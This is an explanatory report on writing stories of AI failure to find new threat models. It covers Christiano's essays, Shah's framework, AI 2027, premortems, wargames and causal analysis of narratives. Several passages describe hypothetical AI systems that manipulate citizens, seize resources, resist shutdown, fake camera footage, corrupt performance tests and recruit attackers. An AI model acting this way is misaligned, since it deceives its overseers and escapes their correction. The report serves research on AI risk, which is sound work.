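# Writing stories of AI failure to discover new threat models

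## Failure stories and threat models

A failure story is a concrete narrative, with actors and a sequence of events, in which artificial intelligence (AI) leads to a catastrophe or a lasting loss of human control. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI write such stories partly because they hope that working out the details will reveal a danger nobody has stated before.

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a short example. Police forces come to rely on AI systems that reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. For a while, people notice when the figures are misleading and adjust the targets. Later, the systems grow too complex for anyone to correct. The figures keep improving, but now because the systems hide police failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens.

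The police belong to the story's plot, while its mechanism is the causal step that remains once the names, dates and setting are removed. People direct powerful systems at a measurable proxy for what they want, and when the systems search hard enough for ways to raise that proxy, a higher score no longer means that people get more of what they wanted. Christiano describes the same mechanism in companies that chase profit and in laws written to look effective.

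Stories with the same setting can also involve different failure mechanisms. Later in the essay, a law enforcement system abruptly starts seizing resources and defends itself when people discover its bad behaviour and try to shut it down. Training has produced a system that seeks influence and behaved well only as long as good behaviour brought it more. Better crime statistics might help in the first case, but in the second they would give the system another standard to game. Christiano acknowledges that the two kinds of failure can't be cleanly separated in practice, but anyone who wants to prevent them has to know which one a story is about.

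### Threat models

A threat model is an account of how a harm comes about. The term is familiar from computer security, where an analyst specifies what an attacker can do and plans the defence around that. The analyst might assume, for example, that the attacker knows one or two undisclosed software flaws and has an accomplice inside the company without administrator rights. Users of LessWrong, an online forum where many failure stories appeared, define a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out, which treats the narrative and the explanation as the same thing. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, defines the term more strictly.

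In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into a development model of how people come to build a powerful AI system and a risk model of how that system then leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably large and permanent loss. His slides show what goes wrong when either part is missing.

A utility maximizer is an AI system that chooses whatever plan scores highest on some fixed measure of value. It has a clear risk model, in which the system pursues power, resources and continued survival because they help with almost any plan. Engineers could try to reduce this risk by building systems that maximize only mildly, penalizing large side effects, or having the system learn its measure of value from human behaviour. But Shah could not find a development model, an account of how engineers would end up with a utility maximizer,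 so he could not estimate how likely the danger was.

By contrast, he thought two kinds of deep learning were plausible routes to powerful AI: large language models, which learn by predicting text, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. But he had no risk model for either, so he had no idea what a solution should look like.

Shah's own attempt at a complete threat model is bad generalization. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks until the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes; his example is a pandemic. The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and still has a high impact, but it no longer does what people want. He considers the development half of the model debatable but more likely than not. The risk half points to things engineers could try, such as inspecting the network to check that it learned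 the right concept, searching for cases of bad generalization, or having the system fall back on a safe policy in unfamiliar conditions.

He adds that both halves must concern the same kind of system. This matters for stories because a narrative that begins with a company training a chatbot and ends with a flawless utility maximizer doesn't explain how one became the other, even if it reads smoothly. Shah thought at the time that the field did not yet have compelling examples of the two halves joined.

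### Misaligned AI, AI takeover and multipolar failure

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen in two ways. In outer misalignment, developers train the system on an objective that fails to capture what they want, as with the police figures above. In inner misalignment, the objective is fine, but the system learns a different goal, such as gaining resources, because that goal also produced high scores during training. Inner misalignment is often compared to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures who care about many other things.

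Misalignment alone is not a catastrophe, since a misaligned system may be too weak to do much. Most of the stories build towards AI takeover, which Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, define as a scenario in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Under this definition, a takeover can happen gradually and without a robot army.

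A multipolar failure is a catastrophe that arises from the interaction of many AI systems, firms or states, with no single one of them responsible. Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, popularized the term. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) consists largely of stories in which humanity dies out and no single human or automated agent is the cause. In unipolar scenarios, by contrast, one superpower, human or artificial, becomes dominant. Takeover and multipolar failure overlap, because several of the takeover scenarios that Clarke and Martin compare involve large numbers of AI systems spread through the economy.

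### Why a story might discover anything

One reason to look for new threat models is that the existing list is probably incomplete. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the views of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance, out of 135 asked, as of August 2020. They disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were highly uncertain about their own estimates. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among the ways it might have happened. According to Clarke and Martin, three well-known takeover scenarios received about half of the total on average, war and misuse about a quarter, and "other" the remaining quarter. Some of the "other" answers turned out to be variations on the named scenarios, so the share those scenarios didn't cover was smaller than a quarter, but that is still a large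 gap for specialists in these risks.

Accidents and near misses teach engineers only about failures that have already happened on existing systems. A permanent loss of human control over AI has not happened yet, and the first occurrence may leave no chance to apply the lesson. Checklists of known harms tend to be general and to miss what is specific to one technology or group of users. Gaps in threat models also have legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act include duties for developers to assess and mitigate threats of losing control over AI, which is hard to do for threats that nobody has described.

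Writing stories is one way to find threats that aren't on the checklist, and people also use it for harms much less extreme than the end of the world. Olteanu and Amershi (2023), at Microsoft Research, helped develop AHA!, a tool for anticipating the harms of an AI product before anyone builds it. The tool combines common ways AI systems misbehave with the effects these could have on different people, and turns each combination into a short vignette. Crowd workers and language models then describe the harm that might follow.

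For advanced AI, the best testimony comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and lead author of the 2025 month-by-month scenario *AI 2027*. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he said that writing a history of the future year by year had forced him to ask what chatbots would say when asked about their feelings, a question he would not otherwise have considered. His favourite example came from a war game in which a player proposed using very capable AI to design a lie detector that works on humans. Rivals could then question each other's leaders every day and verify a treaty that had been unverifiable. In the game, the president also used the device to test people for loyalty, many of them failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed.

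That is decent evidence that the exercise gives participants ideas they had not had before. It is weak evidence that those ideas are new to the field, because the literature may already contain an idea that no participant had heard of. The lie detector also came from a group playing a game, so it does not show that writing stories alone produces such ideas.

Christiano (2021) raised a more basic doubt in *AMA*, his online question session. He described a threat model as "something that everyone can make for themselves", a model of the whole space of threats rather than a short list of items that someone might discover. Another participant replied that people also use the term for a single piece of that space, as security analysts do. The dispute is partly about words. If a threat model covers the whole space, a story can fill in at most one part of it. Some parts still need filling in, though,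 and in the same exchange Christiano mentioned one that he thought nobody had written up very well, in which weak AI systems take over because the world is already falling apart.

### Discovery, forecasting and persuasion

Some people write failure stories to find a mechanism nobody has stated, and some write them to predict what will happen. Others already believe in a danger and want to convince readers it is real, and *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, notes that people often use such narratives to make abstract risks more tangible and relatable. What follows is about the first aim, discovery. A story that reveals no new mechanism can still be an accurate forecast or effective advocacy.

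Few projects separate the aims. AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI, collects short fictional histories called vignettes. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists several purposes: to check that abstract views about the future have a plausible concrete version, to develop intuitions, to notice themes that recur across stories, and to fill out the range of scenarios so that people's thinking is less biased. Noticing themes and filling out the range come closest to discovering new threat models, while checking abstract views tests ideas that somebody already holds.

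Kokotajlo distinguishes scenario forecasts from fiction. He told jasmi.news that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point in an argument, and he thinks it is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. A scenario forecast is a dated narrative that its writers offer as their best guess. He had seen both at a writing workshop, where some participants dated events starting from the present and others described a day in 2035 in the life of someone with an AI husband. *AI 2027* counts as a forecast by this test. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it several times to make it more engaging, but the rewriting was meant to change the prose, not the events.

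The distinction is one of intent, so readers cannot always tell it from the text. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kokotajlo says the probability that events follow *AI 2027* exactly is extremely small, because every added claim lowers it, and he describes the scenario as one branch of a tree.

The line matters less for discovery than he suggests. A forecaster has reason to follow the most likely branch at each fork, but a danger nobody has described may well lie on a less likely one. When Kokotajlo's team invited others to submit scenarios, he marked down an entry in which life is normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of its data centre, and another in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance. Those deductions are fair in a forecasting contest, but they are little help in judging whether either entry contained a causal step worth keeping.

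### A short chronology, and why there were so few stories

Christiano published *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019, noting that none of its concerns were novel. Critch followed with his multipolar stories on 31 March 2021. That June, AI Impacts held a two-day online workshop for writing and criticizing vignettes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, told prospective participants that they needed neither literary merit nor realistic views about the future. His *What 2026 Looks Like*, from the same year, seems to have grown out of such a session. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a successor, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In the successor, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. It is subtitled *Plan A* because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

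In a question session in spring 2021, a participant asked Christiano why people had written so little about concrete ways AI could lead to catastrophe. He guessed at several reasons. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people write vaguer stories that are more likely to be true. A detailed story written in a reasonable amount of time will also contain mistakes that are obvious to readers with the right background, and it is demoralizing to publish one knowing that critics will use the errors against the larger view. The work is slow and hard, it is unclear what anyone should do with the result, and most researchers have a specific plan for reducing risk that excites them more. Finally, many people drawn to this kind of futurism expect AI to go from ordinary to overwhelming very quickly, which leaves less of a story to tell.

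Wrong details are a serious objection to a forecast but a weaker one to a story written for discovery, because a story with a false cast and false dates can still contain one true causal step. Errors that an expert would catch are worse, because the expert may reject the causal step itself. Kokotajlo's figures support Christiano's point about the labour. He told jasmi.news that *What 2026 Looks Like* took him roughly two months at half time, and that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. He has also run sessions in which participants write a scenario in three hours, so the time needed depends on how much research the writer wants behind each step.

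Kokotajlo's own explanation is that the people best placed to write scenarios are busy building AI or trying to make it safe, and that nobody can criticize them later for predictions they never wrote down. The contest drew about 15 entries, and he thought most were very poor.

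## How to write a failure story

The writer of a failure story takes some things as given and works out the rest. The writer can start from the present and move forward in time, assume that the disaster has already happened and reason back to its causes, or pick one way of training AI and look for how it could go wrong. Writers can also leave the open decisions to other people in a tabletop exercise, a role-playing game in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems and their choices determine what happens. These methods tend to turn up different kinds of danger, and writers can combine them, as *AI 2027* does.

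### Writing forward from the present

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that treated everything in the first as settled, and continued this way to 2026. He chose this method because most story writers start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't happen in order to reach an ending.

At each step the writer asks what happens next. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* illustrates this with an example from the essayist Gwern. Many AI strategies amount to beating China in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the range of tasks a person can. Suppose the United States wins by a year, and China's leader responds by declaring a national emergency and starting a crash programme. The United States could spend its year hacking Chinese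 laboratories, lobbying the United Nations to ban rival systems, licensing the technology to China, or enjoying the economic growth. The strategy doesn't specify which of these to do, but the writer has to pick one, and each choice leads to its own dangers.

The writer also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, which means that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what everyone else is doing. For example, two countries in a story might sign a treaty to stop racing towards AGI. Both would be racing without it, so both are probably looking for a way out. If they comply, the story needs to explain why. Real actors sometimes act against their own interests, through ignorance or failure to coordinate, but the AI Futures Project wants the story to state such reasons explicitly.

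One reader objected that the equilibrium test is useless for leaders who act on ego or whim. If China's leader insulted the American president on television, the two countries' incentives would stay the same, but American policy might change a lot. The objection is fair, but a writer can deal with it by including the impulsive president in the story and showing how the impulse changes policy.

Forward writing is good at finding reactions, because the writer has to say how people respond to each new technology and how others respond in turn. For example, Kokotajlo's question about chatbots' feelings grew into a passage in *What 2026 looks like* on what he called chatbot class consciousness. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots and ask about their feelings millions of times a day. When an answer embarrasses a company, it adjusts the training. Flat denials bore users,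 so training gradually favours chatbots that talk about their pain and pleasure and the injustice of their situation. Excerpts spread online, and more people ask the same questions. By the end of the story, nobody can show whether the chatbots mean what they say.

Writing the story led Kokotajlo to a good question, but he told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that his answer was only partly right. He had put too much weight on market forces, and he had missed the possibility that people would post chatbots' answers online, where they would enter the training data of later models and reinforce the behaviour. The loop he missed looks more like a new threat model than the one he described, because it explains how a system could pick up behaviour that no developer chose.

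Another example comes from a private scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI, in which one company takes the lead and starts using its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. He told jasmi.news he realized that companies a few months behind would then have a reason to call for safety rules and transparency, since they no longer expected to win. The equilibrium question leads directly to this idea. But the idea is about the politics of regulation, and by itself it describes something that might slow the leader down. It would become part of a threat model if, for example, officials ignored a justified warning because it came from a competitor.

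Kokotajlo admits that while writing forward he several times found the next development implausible, couldn't think of anything more plausible, and moved on. Readers of the finished story can't see where that happened. The published text stops in 2026. He drafted a 2027 section that included an AI takeover, the most important part of the story, but he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about and never finished the draft. A writer who works forward can therefore spend months on the years before a catastrophe and give up at the point where the risk model should begin.

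### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *AI 2027*. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular outcome. After finishing the first ending, in which the race continues, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. That branch also took several attempts.

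The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they would stop drafting, play a few games, and use the results to decide how to continue. They considered turning one of the games into the scenario but decided to write their own, borrowing from the games where it helped.

More than 100 people commented on the drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Most of the comments arrived in one round at the end of December 2024, and the team spent the next couple of months working through them. The writers asked congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks what would happen in American politics, but they didn't know either, so the team picked a best guess. An earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. When it didn't, the writers changed the story,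 and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation of AI.

Some of *AI 2027* came from supporting research rather than from asking what happens next. Kokotajlo has since explained that the team worked on the scenario and the research in parallel, with edits going back and forth for months. Estimates of computing power went directly into the text. The team also relied largely on early versions of its research on AI goals to decide what the AI systems in the story ultimately want, which is to gain the kinds of power and resources that help with almost any plan. Narrative writing therefore shouldn't get credit for discovering those goals.

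Few people can spare this much time, but Kokotajlo's writing sessions last only three hours, and participants then spend another hour reading each other's scenarios. At one session the organizers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest. He suggests that pairs of writers look for the point where their stories diverge, since they may agree about the next three years and disagree only about what follows. Someone with even less time can accept *AI 2027* up to the first event they don't believe and write a new branch from there.

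*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024) describes a workshop with a more structured process. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything). Participants then reviewed and revised the scenarios in groups of three. For each scenario, they asked how their forecasts, including their probability that humanity loses control, would change if they saw events follow it up to a given stage. A large change between two stages helps locate the causal step, because it means the reader thinks something decisive happened there.

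Short sessions are useful for practice and for finding disagreements. They leave little time to check whether an idea is technically possible, and none to find out whether somebody has already published it.

### Testing a plan with a story

The AI Futures Project also uses forward writing to test policy, and calls this scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and notes where the story doesn't work. Those places are the most useful ones for finding threat models, because each may reveal a failure nobody has planned for.

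Some proposals sound good but turn out to have no content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may have no idea what anyone would actually do. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers, but in a story about AGI, the writer has to say what the retrained workers do next. If they move to manual jobs, the writer must work out how long automated researchers would take to solve robotics and automate those jobs too.

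A proposal can also miss the main problem. Suppose an American company is using an AI system that makes its research fifty times faster but may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company risks losing control of the system if it continues and losing its lead if it stops. A law making AI developers liable for harm would do little to change that choice. According to the project, liability could still help against other dangers, such as criminal misuse, where courts survive long enough to enforce it.

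The team's best example comes from drafting the scenario that became *AI 2040*. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking whether the other side was complying, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and they also changed their real policy priorities. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, Kokotajlo explained that verification matters so much to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other, and either might cheat without it.

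This is a good find for a policy team because it identifies a missing tool and the date by which someone has to build it. But the idea that arms agreements depend on verification is much older than AI, so the discovery was that the plan had assumed the technology would be ready.

In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor who had worked on *AI 2040* for months wrote that gaming out the plan had revealed a huge number of crucial considerations. That may be true, but a contributor is not a neutral judge, and the process didn't catch everything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he possibly regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the international deal. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would probably come first and would make the deal easier to reach. A story can work from beginning to end and still put events in an unlikely order, and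 writing it may leave the writers more confident than they should be.

### Working backwards from a disaster

Backward writing reverses the direction. Its best-known form is the premortem, a planning exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in business. It has four steps:

1. The leader tells the group that their plan has gone ahead and failed badly.
2. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of.
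3. The members read out their reasons one at a time until the group has recorded all of them.
4. The planners use the list to strengthen the plan.

To turn a list of reasons into a failure story, the writer picks one reason and asks what must have been true just before it, then just before that, until the chain reaches the present.

For example, a failure story about the pause in *AI 2040* might start by assuming that the agreement has collapsed and that one side has lost control of a superintelligence before anyone could respond. For that to happen so quickly, that side must have had far more computing power than anyone had when the pause began. It had that power because the agreement allowed new data centres, as long as foreign inspectors could monitor them. When a conflict over Taiwan ended the inspections, each government assumed the other was racing again, and both had the means to race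 faster than before. The mechanism is that a pause which lets computing power build up makes any later race more dangerous.

Kokotajlo discussed this danger with Lawfare but didn't say how the team found it. His rough guess is that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times more would make it about ten times faster. As a fail-safe, the plan has the countries destroy the data centres built under the agreement if the agreement breaks down.

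People often claim that imagining a failure has already happened makes its causes easier to see. In a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that this kind of imagined hindsight improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. He cited a 1989 paper by the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who had asked people to explain events. They varied whether the events were in the past or the future, and whether they told participants that the outcome was certain or that it might not happen.

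People who took the outcome as certain gave longer explanations, with a larger share of concrete events and actions among their reasons. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. The researchers were studying how people explain events and did not test whether the explanations predicted anything correctly, so the experiment supports the claim that certainty produces more reasons but leaves open whether those reasons are better. A writer can apply this by treating the catastrophe as certain. Setting the story in the past tense probably adds little.

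Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak and divided them among five conditions. One group did a premortem, others criticized the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing its pros and cons, and a comparison group did no critique. Confidence in the plan fell most in the premortem group. That is useful if planners are overconfident, but a person could become much less confident in a plan without discovering anything new about it, for example by listing five problems that every epidemiologist already knew.

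Neither experiment asked anyone to invent a threat that specialists had missed, so the case for using premortems to discover threat models rests on analogy. The procedure is also biased, because the writer already knows the ending and can nearly always find some path to it, even one that requires several people to behave foolishly for no reason. One remedy is to reread the finished chain from beginning to end and apply the equilibrium test at each step.

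### Starting from a training method

Forward and backward writing both tend to produce stories about governments and companies. In 2021, Christiano described using stories in a much narrower way in his own technical research. He proposes a method for training an AI system that should remain aligned with human intentions, then looks for any plausible story in which the method produces a system that deliberately deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the method or drops it, and starts again.

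One of his examples begins with a system that sees the world through cameras and chooses actions. Engineers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after each action, and another to predict how people would rate the resulting video. The system then searches for plans whose predicted videos get high ratings.

In the failure story, the first model comes to understand the world better than the people giving the ratings. Some plans would gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to the raters. With that influence, the system could tamper with the cameras and show a fake future that looks better than any real one. So the search for highly rated videos picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and fakes the footage. Nobody gave the system a desire for power, and the failure doesn't depend on it having one.

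Christiano then adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. The system might change configuration files in a way that creates a security flaw nobody understands, and send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Or the engineers might ask it to design a new computing cluster, and it might corrupt the tests they use to measure performance. He considers a story plausible if he can't find a contradiction between it and anything he knows about the world. That standard is low for a forecast, but it is reasonable here because he is looking for training methods that hold up even in the worst case.

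Adding detail can also show that a story is impossible. To challenge a different training method, which looks for a model of the world that humans can understand, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom. It could predict its camera data directly from the simulated atoms and would never need human concepts like "person" or "theft", so people couldn't use its model to check what was really happening. But a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. Christiano then replaced the atomic simulation with a less extreme model that was still alien to human thinking, and the same problem returned, so the failure didn't depend on the impossible detail.

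This procedure is fast because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. It also connects the failure to something engineers can change, which most stories about society don't do. If every proposed method fails, the researcher can look for what the stories have in common and may find a more general reason why the problem is hard.

This method's findings are only as good as its assumptions about what AI systems learn. Christiano accepts that a real neural network wouldn't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of physics, but he argues that a safety method that fails on simple kinds of thinking probably won't work on complicated ones. That seems a good reason to study such cases, but it doesn't provide the development model that Shah asks for, so it doesn't help much in judging how likely the danger is. Stories written this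 way also leave out everything outside the training process, including competitors, customers and regulators.

Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. Even if researchers found such a strategy, they would know only that they had failed to think of a failure story, and a cleverer person, or the AI system itself, might still think of one.

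### Letting other people choose the moves

The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that someone planning alone, however careful or imaginative, can't list the things that would never occur to them. A game gets around this because other people play the rivals, and they will do things the author would not have thought of.

To run a wargame, the organizers write a starting situation and give each player a role with goals and powers. The players act and negotiate over several rounds while a facilitator decides the results of their moves. Afterwards the group discusses the turning points. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals wargame*, for example, adapts the exercise from *AI 2027* to the future of animal welfare. Participants played governments, AI laboratories, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and journalists, in four rounds over three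 hours. The organizers matched roles to the players' expertise. They also ran the original *AI 2027* game once, to learn how it worked, before writing their own version.

Roles also help with the equilibrium test. A solo writer has to remember what every actor wants, but in a game each player looks after one actor's interests and will usually object when the story neglects them. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason its games are useful.

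The longest-running published example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play states and technology companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured game in 2019. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a project page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the designers wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions and get a stronger sense of what gradual AI development might mean. The game has gone through five versions, including an online role-play and an educational board game.

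*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who facilitated 43 of these games over four years. Races between companies destabilized the world of the game. International agreements often emerged but were hard to sustain, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) adds two patterns from the designers' account. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but give it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its technology, and the designers had grown more concerned about this over time.

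The two patterns Axios picked out are close to threat models, because each includes who does what and why. They need some caution as evidence about the real world, because the results rest on the facilitators' experience, and some of the researchers who reported them had designed the game. If every team aims to develop transformative AI before or alongside its rivals, a race is also partly a product of the rules. A researcher can learn more from the choice to attack, because players had other options. But a player who orders a strike in a three-hour game risks nothing, unlike a real head of government.

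Repeated games are better for showing which dangers recur than for finding dangers nobody has described. A facilitator who sees the same betrayal in 30 games learns something about incentives. A new idea is more likely to appear in a single game, when one player does something odd and the others have to respond.

That is how the *AI 2027* team came across its lie detector, in a game that had reached the point where AI systems could do mildly superhuman research at fifty times human speed. The president's loyalty tests could form part of a serious threat model, in which a leader uses AI to remove the people who would refuse an illegal order. In that story, the AI does exactly what its owner wants and the failure is political.

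All four of the team's examples have this problem to some degree. Class consciousness is about how companies and users shape what chatbots say, the regulation example is about companies calling for regulation because they are losing, and the lie detector and the verification gap are about treaties and political power. None describes a new way for an AI system to acquire the wrong goals or escape control. The examples are also self-reports that Kokotajlo or his colleagues recalled afterwards, and people are more likely to remember the exercises that produced something. No one has compared a group that writes stories with a similar group that spends the same hours reading and arguing, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the narrative and how much from thinking about the subject for longer. Judging from the examples, the procedures seem best at helping people notice reactions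 and gaps in preparation that they had overlooked when arguing in the abstract.

### Schelling and the hotline

A Cold War case has a better-documented result. In 1960, Schelling published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about how a nuclear war might start by accident. He discussed several recent novels, including Peter George's *Red Alert*, in which an American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without authorization. The president then has to convince Moscow that he didn't order the attack and help the Soviets stop it.

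A reader who follows that plot step by step will clearly see that, in reality, the two leaders had no fast, direct way to talk to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline, a direct link that at first carried written messages by teleprinter.

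Schelling had proposed such a link, and he credited *Red Alert* with making governments more aware of the need for one. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, also campaigned for a hotline and pressed both presidential candidates on it in 1960, and Gerard Smith had proposed a direct link from inside the State Department. Officials resisted until they saw during the missile crisis how dangerous slow communication could be. So the novel didn't produce the hotline by itself, and the idea may have appeared elsewhere first.

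The story helped an expert get from a general fear of accidental war to a specific problem, the lack of a direct link between the president and Moscow. Analysts already knew that an unauthorized attack could start a war. The story led them to ask what the president would do in the next ten minutes, and they saw that he would need such a link.

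## How to tell a new mechanism from a dramatized one

Writing a story can teach the writer something that specialists already knew. To find out whether the story adds anything to the field, someone has to separate its mechanism from its plot and look for that mechanism in older work. The procedure below is new to this report and combines parts taken from historians, philosophers and risk analysts, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

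1. List the story's events in order, and draw an arrow from each event to the later ones it helps to cause.
2. Delete each event in turn and ask whether the catastrophe still follows.
3. Restate what remains without names, dates or setting.
4. Search for prior statements, meaning earlier texts that already set out the mechanism, in arguments, formal models and fiction.
5. Give a verdict.

A story contains a new mechanism if a search finds no earlier text that states its causal step. It contains a new combination if people already knew each step but nobody had stated their joint effect. Otherwise it is a dramatization, which makes a known mechanism vivid without adding a causal step. Every verdict depends on the search, so an older text found later can overturn it.

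### Drawing the arrows

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) want insurers to put probabilities and costs on stories of AI catastrophe, so in *Dark Speculation* they define what such a story contains. Their definition also works as a checklist for the drawing. A story has a catastrophe, a set of actors (humans, machines or nature), and actions by any of these actors or by humans and machines together. The events are the points of a graph, and each link between two events is labelled with the actor and action that led from one to the next. An arrow that lacks either label is incomplete. Details such as the place and the weather go into a separate list of context for each event.

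A link must run forward in time and connect two events in which the same actor appears, and the writer can't leave out any event involving that actor in between. The last rule is the most useful for a critic. If engineers are testing an AI system in one scene and it is running the power grid in the next, the story breaks this rule until the writer says who connected the system to the grid.

Carpenter and colleagues then add a counterfactual condition. The catastrophe must depend on an earlier action by a human or a machine, such that a different action at that point would have prevented it. A story in which nobody could have changed the outcome fails this condition. It might still come true, but readers can't learn from it where to intervene.

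The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In his 1973 definition, which *Causation, Contexts, and Event Individuation* sets out, one event causes another if the second would happen given the first and would not happen without it. When both events have happened, the first condition is trivially true, so only the second needs to be tested, and deleting an event from a story tests it.

In one example from *Dark Speculation*, a would-be terrorist gets an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory, and spreads it through the New York subway on a February morning, when nobody notices gloves and a mask. Deleting the subway or the winter leaves the mechanism intact, since the attacker could choose another crowded place or another disguise, but without the AI system the attacker wouldn't know how to make the agent. The mechanism is that AI can give dangerous expertise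 to people who had the motive but lacked the skill. Carpenter and colleagues credit that idea to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, so their story dramatizes a known mechanism, and they don't claim otherwise.

Historians have used a similar test on real events. Griffin and Korstad (1998), in *Historical Inference and Event-Structure Analysis*, studied a union drive among black workers at the R.J. Reynolds tobacco plant in North Carolina. They reduced the story to nine short actions, then answered 19 yes-or-no questions, generated by a computer program, about whether a later action required an earlier one "(or a similar event)". They judged that the sit-down strike of June 1943 required an organizing committee, a foreman's abuse of a worker who had fallen behind, and another worker's death on the shop floor. The company decided to speed up production after the committee formed, but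 they judged that this decision did not require the committee or any other earlier action.

The words "or a similar event" are essential for stories about AI. Suppose one company releases a dangerous system because a rival is about to release its own. If the analyst deletes either company, the other causes the same disaster, so under a strict test neither release would count as a cause. The analyst has to delete the kind of event instead, which here means a release by any company. Critch built his multipolar stories so that swapping the companies makes no difference, and an analyst who deleted the companies one at a time would find no causes in those stories.

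Because the analyst answers the program's questions by judgement, Griffin and Korstad tell analysts to log every question, answer and reason so that critics can challenge a specific arrow. Analysts also need to agree on what an arrow means. *Beyond LLMs* (2025), a paper on extracting causal graphs from narratives, allows an arrow if one event is necessary or sufficient for another in combination with other factors, or if it makes the other more probable. The probability test would keep almost everything in a failure story, since a bitter election or a recession makes many disasters a little more likely. Requiring necessity or sufficiency is better for isolating a mechanism, although it will drop some real contributing causes.

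Some events in a story have a cause but no effects. *Causality in Hundreds of Narratives of the Same Events* (Tomai, Thapa and colleagues, 2011) includes a causal graph of a Tweety and Sylvester cartoon, in which the cat's climb up a drainpipe has four causes and three effects, while the can that ends up on his head has one cause and leads to nothing. The researchers analysed 283 spoken retellings, about half of them of this cartoon and the rest of another short video, and found that people were more likely to mention events with many causal connections. This suggests an easy first check, which is to have a few people retell a failure story from memory and see which events they mention.

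### Restating and searching

Removing the drama from a story usually means removing the machine's personality. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that popular accounts imagine a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators, although AI could do harm without consciousness or hostility. They write each route to catastrophe as a chain and insist that every step needs its own argument. A restatement of the story's mechanism should keep those steps, because a single phrase such as "loss of control" covers too many different chains.

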